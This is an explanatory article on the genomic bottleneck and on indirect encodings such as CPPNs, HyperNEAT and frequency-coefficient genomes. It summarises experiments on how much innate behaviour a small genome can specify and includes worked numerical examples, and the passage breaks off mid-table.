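# Genomic bottlenecks and indirect encoding: experiments on how much innate behavior and motivation a small genome can specify

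## Why a genome cannot list the connections of a brain

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the amount of information an animal's genome can hold and the much larger amount needed to list every connection in its brain. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) introduced the term, although biologists had long recognized the mismatch. It is puzzling because many animals can do a great deal with almost no experience. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a young spider hunts without being taught. If the genome has no room for the wiring diagram behind such abilities, it must specify them in some shorter way.

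Researchers study that shorter way with artificial neural networks. They treat a small set of numbers as a genome, use it to generate all the connections of a much larger network, and measure how well the large network does its task before any training of its own. They call the result its innate performance. The experiments bear on how much of an animal's behavior and motivation a small genome can fix in advance. AI researchers are also interested in innate motivation, and they disagree about whether the way humans acquire values is a guide to what training does to an AI system.

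### Weights, training and encodings

An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A weight is the strength of one connection and corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. A network's behavior depends largely on its weights. If each of N neurons can connect to all N, there are N² weights to set, so a network of a thousand neurons has a million weights.

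Most networks start with random weights and acquire their abilities through training, usually by gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number. A computer then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that number, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. In supervised learning, the examples come with correct answers, such as labels for photographs. Reinforcement learning provides no correct answers. The network chooses actions, a reward signal scores the outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, without the reward prescribing any particular action. A genome could similarly specify innate motivation, rather than innate behavior, by setting what counts as rewarding and leaving the actions to learning.

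A direct encoding of an artificial network lists every weight separately, so the genome grows as fast as the network. An indirect encoding holds a rule or function that is reused to produce many weights. In a simple example from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbors specifies a grid of any size. One change to this rule rewires the whole grid, whereas one change to a direct encoding alters a single connection. However, a short rule cannot produce every possible pattern of connections.

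Animals change through two nested processes. In the outer loop, evolution alters the genome over many generations. In the inner loop, an individual learns during its lifetime. Zador compares evolution to slow reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. The comparison is limited because learning can change synapses directly, while evolution can change them only through the genome. In the artificial experiments, the outer loop may be simulated evolution, which mutates genomes and keeps the better ones, or gradient descent on the genome.

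### The worm and the human

DNA is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four kinds. Identifying one of four kinds takes two yes-or-no answers, so each nucleotide carries at most two bits.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Recording whether a connection exists takes one bit for each ordered pair of neurons, or about 9×10⁴ bits (302 × 302) in total. The worm's genome is about 10⁸ positions long and can therefore hold 2×10⁸ bits, more than two thousand times the size of this list. Even a list with ten bits per pair, enough to record the strength of each connection in some detail, would fill less than half of one percent of the genome. The worm's wiring is also largely the same across individuals of an inbred strain. A list of connections would fit in the genome, but this does not prove that the genome contains one.

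For a human brain, using one bit per pair of neurons would waste space, because about 10¹¹ neurons make 10²² pairs and almost none of those pairs share a synapse. It is shorter to list only the connections that exist, giving the address of each one's target. Addressing one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. At a thousand synapses per neuron there are 10¹⁴ synapses, so the list takes 3.7×10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3×10⁹ positions and holds at most 6×10⁹ bits, so the list is roughly 600,000 times too long to fit.

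| | Neurons | Bits to list the connections | Bits in the genome | List divided by genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 302 | 9×10⁴ | 2×10⁸ | about 1/2,000 |
| Human cortex (Shuvaev and colleagues) | 10¹⁰ | at least 10¹⁵ | about 10⁹ | about 10⁶ |
| Whole human brain (Zador) | 10¹¹ | 3.7×10¹⁵ | about 6×10⁹ | about 6×10⁵ |

The two human figures differ mainly because Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, while Zador counts the whole brain, which has ten times as many neurons. Their total is consistent with about 3,000 synapses per neuron at 33 bits per address, while Zador assumes a round 1,000 synapses per neuron. They also round the genome down to 10⁹ bits, while Zador rounds it up to a gigabyte, which is eight times as much. Neither count includes synaptic strengths, which would add a few bits per synapse. None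 of these choices comes close to closing the gap of five or six orders of magnitude between what the genome can hold and what a list of connections would require.

Genome size is only an upper bound on the information an animal's DNA carries about its wiring. The same DNA is also used to build the liver and skeleton, many of its sequences repeat, and much of it has no known function. If nine tenths of the human genome did nothing and a tenth of the remainder concerned neural wiring (both fractions are guesses), its 750 megabytes would shrink to 7.5 megabytes. As a limit on everything an animal inherits about its wiring, the bound is approximate, because offspring receive more than a DNA sequence from their parents, including an egg or womb to develop in and, for many, care.

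No law of biology fixes the size of a genome. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human genome. Zador infers from this that ours could have been much larger and that its small size may be useful. A tight limit would favor general wiring rules over details that happen to suit one set of circumstances. The lungfish is weak support for this inference, because it shows that cells can carry that much DNA but not that natural selection could keep it all in working order. Even a human genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain.

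### What animals can do at birth

The genome's inability to hold the list does not by itself show that much of behavior is innate, because a genome could build a blank network with a good learning method and leave the rest to experience. Zador doubted that animals have enough time to learn so much. When he wrote, a large supervised training run could use 10⁷ labeled examples. A child who asked for one label per second, day and night, would need about four months to collect as many, and nobody labels most of what a child sees. Many researchers concluded that children must rely on unsupervised learning, which finds regularities in data without labels. Zador replied that humans are a misleading case because their childhood is so long. Many animals function well after 10⁶ or even 10⁵ seconds of life (about twelve days or a little over one), and he doubted that even a very clever unsupervised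 method could learn so much so fast. He proposed instead that much of the brain's structure is already in place at birth, and that evolution shaped this structure through the lives of a vast number of ancestors.

Some of his examples are better evidence of innate behavior than others. Squirrels jump from tree to tree within months of birth, which leaves plenty of time for practice. The colt is better evidence because it has much less time to practice. The best evidence comes from deer mice, whose species differ in the length and complexity of the burrows they dig. Pups raised by mothers of another species grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. This experiment separates inheritance from upbringing, which observing a behavior soon after birth cannot do. It does not show how much a young mouse learns from its own digging.

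Some of his other examples are closer to wants than to actions. Without prior learning, blood attracts sharks and the smell of fox urine repels rats. Mice respond defensively to a shape that looms overhead, which is a behavior, whereas an animal attracted to a smell still has to find its own way to the source.

Such innate abilities have a straightforward evolutionary advantage. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, and a competitor that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is the better strategy when it leads to a higher final level, as it does where conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn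 where the local groves are.

Zador and Shuvaev and colleagues both acknowledge that there is no sharp border between "innate" and "learned". In the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, certain cells map a space by becoming active when the rat is at a particular spot. Such a map appears the first time young pups explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to form one seems to be innate, but what the map contains depends on the space. Similarly, monkeys that grew up without seeing any face prefer faces when they first see them, yet they must learn to recognize each individual. Blumberg (2022), in *Development evolving*, goes much further, arguing that words such as "hardwired" and "genetically determined" describe instincts badly, because behavior typical of a species develops anew in every individual.

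If Blumberg is right, a list of an animal's innate behaviors is not a list of what its genome contains. Inherited differences can still produce large and specific differences in behavior without instruction, which is a weaker form of Zador's claim. The problem mostly disappears in artificial networks, because the experimenter decides when training begins and can easily measure innate performance before then. But this setup also removes the long interplay of growth and experience that Blumberg has in mind.

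### Three limits under one name

People now use "genomic bottleneck" to mean more than the number of bits in a genome. In September 2021, two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo said that because of the genomic bottleneck, each human has to rederive all the knowledge about the world that their parents already had. He added that with a looser bottleneck, individual humans would have been much less capable of performing novel tasks, and Yudkowsky agreed. The transcript is dated 15 November on GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Readers in the comments used the same phrase to refer to different obstacles.

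One commenter took the bottleneck to be a limit on how much the genome can store. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, though the *C. elegans* genome could hold a list of the worm's connections many times over. The commenter doubted that size held humans back, because most of the genome is junk and evolution could have used that space if more inherited information had been worth having. Others answered that junk needs no maintenance, whereas useful DNA decays unless selection removes harmful mutations.

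A further comment quantified this by assuming that each individual has n offspring (crediting half of each child to each parent), one of which survives to reproduce. Selection then picks one out of n, which supplies log₂(n) bits of correction per generation, or two bits when n is four. If the number of useful bits multiplied by the mutation rate exceeds that amount, the genome loses function with every generation. This reasoning implies a limit on how much information a species can maintain, however much DNA its cells can carry. The first commenter held that each gene imposes only a fixed burden, which its own advantage can offset. The reply was that all genes share the same small supply of correction. The commenters did not settle this, and the one who made the calculation admitted to not having studied evolutionary genetics.

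Another reader thought the relevant constraint was a **decoding limit** rather than storage, because the genome acts on the brain only through development. It might make a child more interested in people, but it cannot install the method for adding numbers. The Tech Interactive's *How are “instincts” passed on through genetics?* illustrates this with the newly hatched sea turtle, which crawls to the ocean without learning to. No stretch of its DNA is an instruction to crawl there. Its genes encode proteins that help build a nervous system, which responds to the downward slope of the sand and the light on the horizon. The turtle also shows, as another participant objected, that the decoding limit does not rule out specific behaviors. It restricts how the genome can produce them. A technique for chipping flint might take up very little storage and still be out of reach if no small set of mutations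 leads to a brain that makes those movements.

The same objector preferred a third reading, the **transmission limit**: what an animal learns is not written back into its genes. If a rat learns the layout of its surroundings, its pups must still learn it themselves. This reading is closest to Ngo's original remark, which was about knowledge the parents already had. Animals can still pass knowledge from one brain to another through teaching and imitation, but this doesn't change the genome.

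Epigenetics, the study of chemical changes that alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence, may offer an exception. In *The Evolutionary Roots of Instinct*, Cudmore asks whether some instincts became fixed through such changes and through what ancestors had learned. Her example is a rat pup whose mother often licks and grooms it. The pup later reacts less strongly to stress because of epigenetic changes in its hippocampus. The mother's behavior does affect the activity of her pup's genes, but it does so through care after birth and changes the pup's general level of reactivity, which does not resemble the inheritance of a learned map.

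Ngo replied in the thread that the phrase was meant to cover all three obstacles, and agreed that genome size was probably not the main one. Ngo also said it would count against the claim if genomes carry so little knowledge mainly because more would not have been useful. Fawns that walk soon after birth show that evolution can make a demanding skill innate. Ngo answered that deer presumably had a very long time to evolve this skill, while the claim was about rapid change.

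The artificial experiments do not impose the three limits equally. Shuvaev and colleagues enforce the storage limit strictly by making the genome much smaller than the network it generates. They relax the transmission limit, because they repeatedly fit the small network that serves as their genome (the g-network) to weights that training has already improved.

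## Generating weights from a small pattern function: CPPNs and HyperNEAT

Methods that evolve a genome instead of fitting it to trained weights keep the transmission limit in place. In most of these experiments the generated network never learns, so evolution selects genomes for innate performance. HyperNEAT, the best-known of these methods, computes the weight of each connection from the positions of the two neurons it joins.

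### Grammars, dividing cells and short programs

Indirect encodings are older than HyperNEAT. In 1990 Hiroaki Kitano evolved grammars, which are sets of rules that each replace one symbol with a two-by-two block of new symbols. After n rounds, a single starting symbol becomes a 2ⁿ-by-2ⁿ table whose entries specify which neurons connect. Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from the early 1990s, starts from one cell. Its genome is a tree of instructions for dividing and rewiring cells, and the cells and connections present when the instructions run out form the network. Both methods can build large networks from few symbols. However, *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution* (Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez, 2012) points out that a small change to such a genome can produce a very different network, which makes gradual improvement difficult.

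Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 approach was more general. The survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes it as a search through computer programs, favoring short, fast ones, for a program that outputs a working set of weights. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given set of weights is the Kolmogorov complexity of those weights, which is the theoretical minimum size of a genome that encodes them. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but any program that outputs the weights gives an upper bound. Later encodings gave up some of this generality for a small vocabulary that evolution can search more easily.

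### Symmetry from a Gaussian, repetition from a sine

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, generates patterns by combining a handful of mathematical functions of position. Stanley's *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* proposed CPPNs in 2006 as a way to produce the kinds of patterns found in embryos without simulating growth. In an insect embryo, chemical gradients run from head to tail and from side to side, and the local concentrations determine which body part forms where. Later gradients depend on earlier ones. Stanley proposed writing each gradient as a function and feeding the output of one function into the next, so that the order of the functions takes the place of the order of events in development.

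A CPPN has the same structure as a neural network, but its nodes apply a variety of functions to their summed inputs, and the network takes coordinates as input. To draw a picture, a computer enters the x and y of one point, reads off a brightness, and repeats this for every other point. Each point's value is computed without using its neighbors' values, whereas cells in an embryo signal to each other. Because the function has a value everywhere, the picture can be drawn at any resolution.

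The functions determine which regularities can be described with few nodes. The Gaussian e^(−x²) squares its input, so it gives 0.61 at points 0.7 to the left and right of the midline. A node that receives x only through this Gaussian therefore produces a symmetrical pattern. A sine returns to the same value every 2π, so a node that receives x only through a sine repeats its pattern at regular intervals, like the segments of an insect. Feeding the Gaussian into the sine produces two sets of segments that mirror each other. Adding plain x to a repeating pattern makes each repetition a little different from the last, like the fingers of a hand.

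Evolution chooses a CPPN's functions and connections using NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002 for evolving ordinary neural networks. NEAT by itself is a direct encoding. It starts with very small networks, which mutations change by adjusting weights and adding connections and nodes. NEAT numbers each new piece of structure so that it can match the corresponding genes of two parents when it combines them. It also groups similar networks into species and makes each network compete mainly within its own species, so a new structure has time to improve before it competes with the whole population. The main change for CPPNs is that each new node receives a randomly chosen function.

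Stanley's evidence at this stage consisted of pictures that people evolved by choosing which ones should breed. Over the generations, they obtained symmetrical, segmented and increasingly elaborate forms. This showed that CPPNs readily produce regular patterns, but not that such patterns were useful for controlling behavior.

### From pictures to connections

A point in a picture has two coordinates. A connection has two ends, so it needs four. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, used this fact to turn CPPNs into an encoding for neural networks. The experimenter first gives every neuron a position, usually one that reflects the layout of the task, such as a grid with one input neuron per pixel of an image. Researchers call this arrangement of neurons the substrate. For each pair of neurons that could connect, the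 computer enters both positions into the CPPN and takes the output as the weight:

w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

If the output is close to zero, HyperNEAT leaves the connection out. In a common variant, the CPPN has a second output that determines whether the connection exists, and the first output sets only its strength. HyperNEAT then tests the finished network on the task and uses the network's score as the CPPN's score, and NEAT breeds the next generation of CPPNs. The "hypercube" in HyperNEAT's full name is the four-dimensional space of possible connections.

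A very small CPPN is enough to show the procedure. Its one hidden node is a Gaussian, which receives x₁ with weight 1 and x₂ with weight −1 and passes its result to the output with weight 1. The y coordinates have no effect, so

w = e^(−(x₁ − x₂)²)

and the genome consists of three numbers. Now place two input neurons in a row, at x = −1 and x = 1, and two output neurons in a second row at the same values of x. The input and output at −1 have the same horizontal position, so their connection has weight e⁰ = 1, and so does the connection between the two neurons at 1. Each diagonal connection spans a horizontal distance of 2 and has weight e⁻⁴, about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.2 the diagonals disappear, and each input connects only to the output directly opposite.

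The same genome also works for larger rows. If each row holds five neurons, at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, there are 25 possible connections:

| Horizontal distance | Weight | Number of connections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5 | kept |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 8 | kept |
| 1 | 0.37 | 6 | kept |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 4 | left out |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | left out |

Each input now excites a neighborhood of outputs, most strongly the one opposite. With 100 neurons in each row, the same three numbers would generate 10,000 weights before the threshold. The compression ratio (network parameters divided by genome parameters) would be about 3,300. However, querying the CPPN at a higher resolution does not guarantee the same behavior. The incoming weights of the middle output add up to 3.3 in the row of five, but those of an output near the middle of the row of 100 add up to about 74, because many more inputs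 are close enough to connect to it.

Suppose a mutation adds a link with weight 0.3 directly from x₁ to the output of the CPPN. In the four-neuron network, the weights of the two direct connections change from 1 and 1 to 0.7 and 1.3. The diagonal connections, which did not exist before, get weights of −0.28 and 0.32. Because one change to the genome alters every weight, it can shift the whole pattern efficiently, but this makes it harder to correct a single wrong weight.

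### Tests of HyperNEAT

Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci tested the method on food gathering and visual discrimination. In the visual task, the network's input is a field containing a large square and a small one, and its most active output neuron has to mark the center of the large square. During evolution the field measured 11 by 11, which allows 11⁴, or 14,641, connections between inputs and outputs. The researchers then used the evolved CPPNs to generate networks for larger fields, up to 55 by 55, and reported that networks with over eight million connections still performed the task.

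The ratio of network to genome is impressive, but the task suits the encoding unusually well. A rule much like the one in the worked example nearly solves it. If every input excites the outputs near its own position, the output at the middle of the larger square receives the most excitation. The rule is the same everywhere in the field. The sums grow with the resolution, but this does little harm because only the most active output counts.

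*HyperENTM* (Merrild, Rasmussen and Risi, 2017) scaled up a task with more parts. Networks with an external memory had to store a sequence of up to ten bit strings and then repeat it. On short strings, NEAT with a direct encoding did best. On nine-bit strings, only one of the three methods found any solutions in 20 runs of up to 10,000 generations: a version of HyperNEAT that started from a hand-made CPPN favoring connections between neurons with similar coordinates. Some of the networks evolved on nine-bit strings could then handle 1,000-bit strings without further evolution, even though this increased the number of possible connections from 460 to about four million.

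Some of the regularity in this result came from outside the genome. The experimenters had lined up each input bit with the memory cell that should store it, and the hand-made starting CPPN already favored connections between aligned neurons. In HyperNEAT generally, the positions of the neurons carry information about the task, and a compression ratio that counts only the CPPN's parameters omits it.

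Handwritten digits were much harder. In *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning*, Verbancsics and Harguess (2013) tested HyperNEAT on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of the digits 0 to 9, on which guessing gives about 10 percent correct. Over 30 runs of 2,500 generations, the generated networks averaged 23.9 percent on new images. Arranging the neurons as a convolutional network, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image, raised this only to 27.7 percent. Verbancsics and Harguess attributed the poor results to the problem in the worked example. Telling digits apart requires fine adjustments to particular weights, but a change to a CPPN shifts the entire pattern.

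They then used a CPPN to generate the early layers of the network and gradient descent to train the final layers. The CPPN's score was the accuracy of the combined network after training, so evolution was selecting for how well a network could learn rather than for innate performance. Accuracy rose to 58.4 percent with the ordinary layout and 92.1 percent with the convolutional one. The gain can't be credited entirely to the evolved layers, because the final layers trained on all 60,000 training images, whereas a run of HyperNEAT alone had used 300. The result still fits the biological picture in which a genome sets up coarse structure and experience adjusts it.

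### Letting the genome place the neurons

Sebastian Risi and Stanley developed ES-HyperNEAT (evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT), which they described in 2012, so that experimenters would not have to position every neuron by hand. The experimenter still places the inputs and outputs, but the CPPN determines where the neurons between them go. The algorithm divides the sheet of possible positions into four squares, divides each of those into four, and keeps dividing wherever the CPPN's output varies a lot within a square. It puts neurons in the regions of high variance because neighboring neurons in a region where the output barely changes would have nearly identical weights, so adding more of them would achieve little. The same pattern that sets the weights therefore also determines the number and arrangement of neurons, with no extra genes.

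A newer version, EMR-HyperNEAT, is faster because it evaluates all candidate positions at once on a graphics processor and then discards the uninformative ones. Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, used it with between 84 and 21,844 candidate positions, depending on how finely they divided the sheet. Even when the algorithm chooses where to place neurons, accuracy on the MNIST digits has stayed well below that of gradient methods, which exceed 98 percent. Claret and colleagues cite their group's earlier scores of 29 percent with ES-HyperNEAT and 49 percent after dividing the image among several specialized networks.

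### Weights as frequency coefficients

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers, like the pixels of an image, so methods of image compression can also serve as an encoding. The JPEG format describes a picture as a sum of waves and throws away most of the fine ones, because brightness usually changes gradually from one pixel to the next. Koutník and colleagues applied the same discrete cosine transform to neural networks. Their genome is a short list of coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave. For a single row of N weights, the decoding formula is

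w_k = (1/√N) · (c₀ + 2 Σ c_n cos[πn(k + ½)/N])

where k runs from 0 to N − 1 and the sum runs over n from 1 to N − 1. The coefficient c₀ sets the general level, c₁ adds a slope across the row, and later coefficients add finer ripples. With four weights, c₀ = 2, c₁ = 1 and the rest zero, the weights are 1.92, 1.38, 0.62 and 0.08, so two numbers describe a smooth decline. For a matrix, the computer applies the transform along the columns and then along the rows. As with a CPPN, the genome's length is independent of the network's size, and Koutník and colleagues illustrated this by decoding one genome of five numbers into networks of three different sizes.

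This encoding has some advantages over HyperNEAT. A small change to a coefficient always makes a small change to the weights, whereas adding a node or link to a CPPN can change them abruptly. The coefficients also come in order of importance, so an experimenter can add or remove detail one coefficient at a time. The encoding can represent any matrix if it has as many coefficients as there are weights, but with few coefficients it can represent only matrices in which neighboring weights are similar.

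Koutník and colleagues tested it on a simulated octopus arm floating in water. The arm has ten compartments with three muscles each, and the network has to bring the arm's tip to a target from three different starting positions, using 82 measurements of the arm's state. They tried one controller with 728 weights that moved the muscles in groups, and another with 3,680 weights that moved each muscle separately. Compared with a direct encoding, searching over coefficients cut the number of values to evolve by up to a hundredfold, found solutions faster, and produced controllers that worked in a wider range of conditions. Here too the layout contained knowledge of the task, because the researchers arranged the coefficients so that weights for adjacent compartments, and for muscles with the same function, were neighbors.

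A year later, Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evolved networks that receive video. A vision-based version of the octopus task required over 3,000 weights. A much larger controller, with over a million weights, drove a car around a track in the racing simulator TORCS. Entrants in TORCS competitions normally use a small set of measurements chosen for driving, but as *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (2013) explains, this network received only images from the driver's position. Video suits the encoding because adjacent pixels tend to need similar weights. Still, the result shows that evolution can find a working controller of this size through a compact genome, without a teacher or any learning by the network itself.

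Gradient descent, like evolution, can set the coefficients. Because the weights depend smoothly on the coefficients, gradient descent can pass its corrections back through the transform. *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space* (2021) applied this to recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, and tested several degrees of compression. It also proposed using a second network to produce the coefficients, so that the weights could vary with the context.

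### Choosing a function for each neuron

A CPPN mixes many functions, but in standard HyperNEAT every neuron in the generated network uses the same one, usually tanh, a curve that rises from −1 to 1. Claret and colleagues added a CPPN output that chooses one of 18 functions for each neuron. To find out how much this choice matters, they first gave all neurons the same function and evolved networks for parity, the task of reporting whether an odd number of inputs are on. They ran each test 30 times and, for comparison, trained small conventional networks by gradient descent.

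| Function in all neurons | Evolved, 4 inputs | Evolved, 8 inputs | Gradient descent, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 100% solved | 100% solved | 0% solved |
| Tanh | 0% solved | 0% solved | 100% solved |

Periodic functions such as sine suit parity because the answer alternates as each input is switched on. A single neuron that computes cos(πk), where k is the number of active inputs, gives 1 for every even k and −1 for every odd k. Networks of steadily rising functions such as tanh can also represent parity, but they need a separate neuron for each count from 1 to n, with output weights that alternate in sign. Evolution never found this arrangement with tanh for four or more inputs, even though many of the failed networks had enough neurons. Gradient descent found it easily, but failed with sine because its small starting weights keep the neurons where sine is almost a straight line.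 What a compact genome can specify therefore depends on the search method as well as the encoding.

The case for giving different neurons different activation functions is weaker. On a task of separating points in concentric circles, networks with functions chosen by the CPPN succeeded in 66.7 percent of runs, while networks that used one function throughout never succeeded. But in another experiment by the same group, networks that used sine for every neuron solved the task every time. This suggests that having a suitable function available matters more than mixing several.

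In a follow-up, *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) started evolution with four functions that never oscillate and compared rules for changing the set of available functions between generations. With a rule that cycles functions in and out on a 20-generation schedule, 95 percent of 60 runs solved four-input parity, compared with 65 percent with random changes. After tuning, the random method succeeded about as often as the better rules but was slower. Steadily rising functions can solve parity, although the paper's introduction says this is mathematically impossible. The group's own construction with one neuron per count does so, as do nine evolved solutions in the follow-up, which avoided oscillating functions by having neurons take the largest or smallest of their inputs instead of the sum. All of these tasks are small,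 and the parity problems had at most eight inputs.

### Adding developmental age

Querying a CPPN again on a denser grid resembles growth only loosely. As an animal develops, its neurons also change position and response speed, and it has to behave successfully throughout. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) asked whether a single CPPN could produce a working network at every age. They made age an input to the CPPN. Risi and Stanley had earlier used a similar approach, giving a CPPN the leg length of a four-legged robot and obtaining controllers for intermediate lengths that evolution had not used.

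The CPPN in the new experiments has seven inputs: the two neurons' four coordinates, the horizontal and vertical offsets between them (halved), and an age T that runs from 0 to 1. One output gives the weight and the other determines whether the connection exists. The initial CPPNs had two hidden nodes and at most 32 connections. A new node at first passes its input on unchanged, which avoids the abrupt jump that Koutník and colleagues criticized. A fixed schedule determines which neurons exist at each age and where they are, and the CPPN then computes the weights between them.

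Fehrman and colleagues used two such schedules. In Fish, a simplified model of a growing fish's visual system, the neurons between the eyes and the motor outputs increase from 80 to 164. In Ring, an abstract design with more extreme growth, they increase from 20 to 296. In both, the number of sensory cells doubles and the neurons come to respond twice as fast. The networks controlled a simulated animal in two tasks. In the optomotor response task, the animal turns to swim in the direction of moving stripes. In the phototaxis task, it approaches a light that occasionally changes position.

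Some CPPNs evolved only on the youngest network, as in ordinary HyperNEAT, and others only on the mature one. The rest received the age as an input and evolved on 3, 5 or 15 ages, with selection based on their average score across those ages. Every genome had 15 trials per generation, however many ages they covered. Each of the five conditions had five runs of 200 generations for every combination of schedule and task. The researchers then tested all the resulting CPPNs at 11 ages. In most conditions, most of these ages had not been used during evolution.

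CPPNs that had evolved at a single age generally failed at others. For example, the Fish network from ordinary HyperNEAT hardly responded to changes in stripe direction at ages it had not evolved on, and its counterpart evolved at maturity often spun continuously. CPPNs that had evolved on several ages did well across the whole range, although less consistently in phototaxis than in following stripes. Three ages were often enough. In the stripe task with the Ring schedule, all five three-age runs performed stably throughout development.

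Extra neurons were not the only reason ordinary HyperNEAT failed. When Fehrman and colleagues prevented new neurons from appearing but let the original ones move and speed up as usual, HyperNEAT's networks still failed at later ages. Dense re-querying only adds neurons, so it is an easier test than development.

The successful networks had no common strategy. Some lost connections with age and others did not, and the balance of excitation and inhibition also shifted in different directions. Most used the neurons that appeared later, but the best networks from the 15-age condition followed stripes almost as well without those neurons, under both schedules.

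In 58 of the 60 runs that supplied age as an input, the evolved CPPN had a path from that input to at least one output. The input still may not have been necessary, because no condition evolved a CPPN at several ages without supplying the age. The improvement may come mostly from selection at several ages, which favors connection rules that tolerate growth.

Fehrman and colleagues also set the growth schedules by hand and kept the animal's body the same size. The CPPN adapts the wiring to a growing brain, but its genome does not encode the birth and movement of neurons. Networks grown by local rules have to encode some of those steps too.

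## Which weight patterns a small genome can and cannot describe

In the worked example, three numbers could generate 10,000 weights because all the weights followed one rule. If the 10,000 weights were unrelated, there would be no such rule, and a few numbers could not generate them. The two cases differ in regularity, which *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) defines as the compressibility of the information describing a structure. Regular structures typically have symmetries or repeated parts.

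A weight pattern's description length is the number of bits in the shortest genome from which a given decoder can rebuild it. The decoder is whatever turns the genome into a network, such as HyperNEAT or, in an animal, development. Description length therefore depends on the decoder as well as the pattern. The cosine encoding can describe a smooth decline across a row of weights with a couple of coefficients, but it needs nearly all its coefficients to describe a single strong weight among zeros, because a spike contains waves of almost every frequency. A decoder that reads a position and a value could produce the same spike from two numbers.

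### How many networks a genome can specify

A genome of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values. If each value produces one network, the genome can specify at most 2ᵇ different networks, whichever decoder is used.

A 100 by 100 matrix whose weights are each either 0 or 1 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. A 200-bit genome can specify at most 2²⁰⁰ of them, or about one in 10²⁹⁵⁰. A different decoder would change which patterns the genome can specify, but it could not raise this limit.

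Settling for an approximate match helps surprisingly little. The number of matrices that differ from a given one in at most a fraction d of their weights (for d below one half) is about 2 to the power 10,000 × H(d), where

H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d)

The reachable matrices and their near matches can cover most of the possibilities only if 200 + 10,000 × H(d) is at least about 10,000. H(d) must then be about 0.98, which makes d about 0.42. For a typical matrix, even the best 200-bit genome would therefore get only about 58 percent of the weights right, compared with 50 percent for coin flips.

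The same arithmetic shows how many exceptions to a rule a genome can specify. Identifying one weight among 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) bits, or 14 when rounded up. If a rule takes up 60 bits of the genome, the remaining 140 bits can specify ten exceptions at arbitrary positions. A matrix that follows the rule in 90 percent of its weights and breaks it at random in the other 10 percent needs about 10,000 × H(0.1), or 4,700 bits, for the exceptions alone, which is almost half the length of a full list.

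### Many networks can solve the same task

The counting argument rules out almost all weight matrices, but not necessarily almost all useful behavior, because many matrices solve the same task and the genome needs to specify only one of them. For example, suppose the 10,000 weights connect 100 inputs to 100 hidden neurons. Rearranging the hidden neurons, along with all their connections, changes the matrix but not what the network does. There are 100! such arrangements, or about 2⁵²⁵.

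Suppose a task requires particular values for 150 of the weights and leaves the others free. One matrix in 2¹⁵⁰ solves it. Even if the matrices produced by the 200-bit genomes had no relation to the task, we would expect about 2⁵⁰ genomes to work. If the task fixed 300 weights, the expected number would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so success would depend on a decoder whose regularities match the task's.

Counting can also be applied directly to behavior. Before any learning, a genome that produces one network also produces one set of responses to any fixed inputs. A task that requires 300 unrelated yes-or-no answers has 2³⁰⁰ possible answer sheets, and 200-bit genomes can produce at most one in 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Having many networks that give the same answers doesn't help, because the answers themselves have no short description. Learning can overcome this limit because experience supplies information that the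 genome does not contain.

These calculations concern which networks a genome could specify. They do not show whether evolution would find a suitable genome, which is a question for experiments.

### Varying the regularity of a task

Researchers had mostly tested indirect encodings on highly regular problems, or on problems whose regularity they had not measured. Clune and colleagues used three tasks whose regularity they could adjust. They compared HyperNEAT with a version of NEAT that evolves each weight of a fixed network separately, and on the third task they also used ordinary NEAT.

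In the target weights task, a network with 81 weights had to match a target network. The researchers gave a fraction of the target weights a single shared value and chose each of the others at random. In the bit mirroring task, each of 49 inputs had to control one particular output and none of the other 48. The most regular version paired each input with the output at the same row and column, while less regular versions moved some of the paired outputs to random columns and then to random rows as well. In the third task, a simulated four-legged robot had to travel as far as possible in six seconds. Its legs were identical at first, but the researchers could add a small, fixed error to the angles of up to 12 joints.

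| Task | HyperNEAT did better | A direct encoding did better |
|---|---|---|
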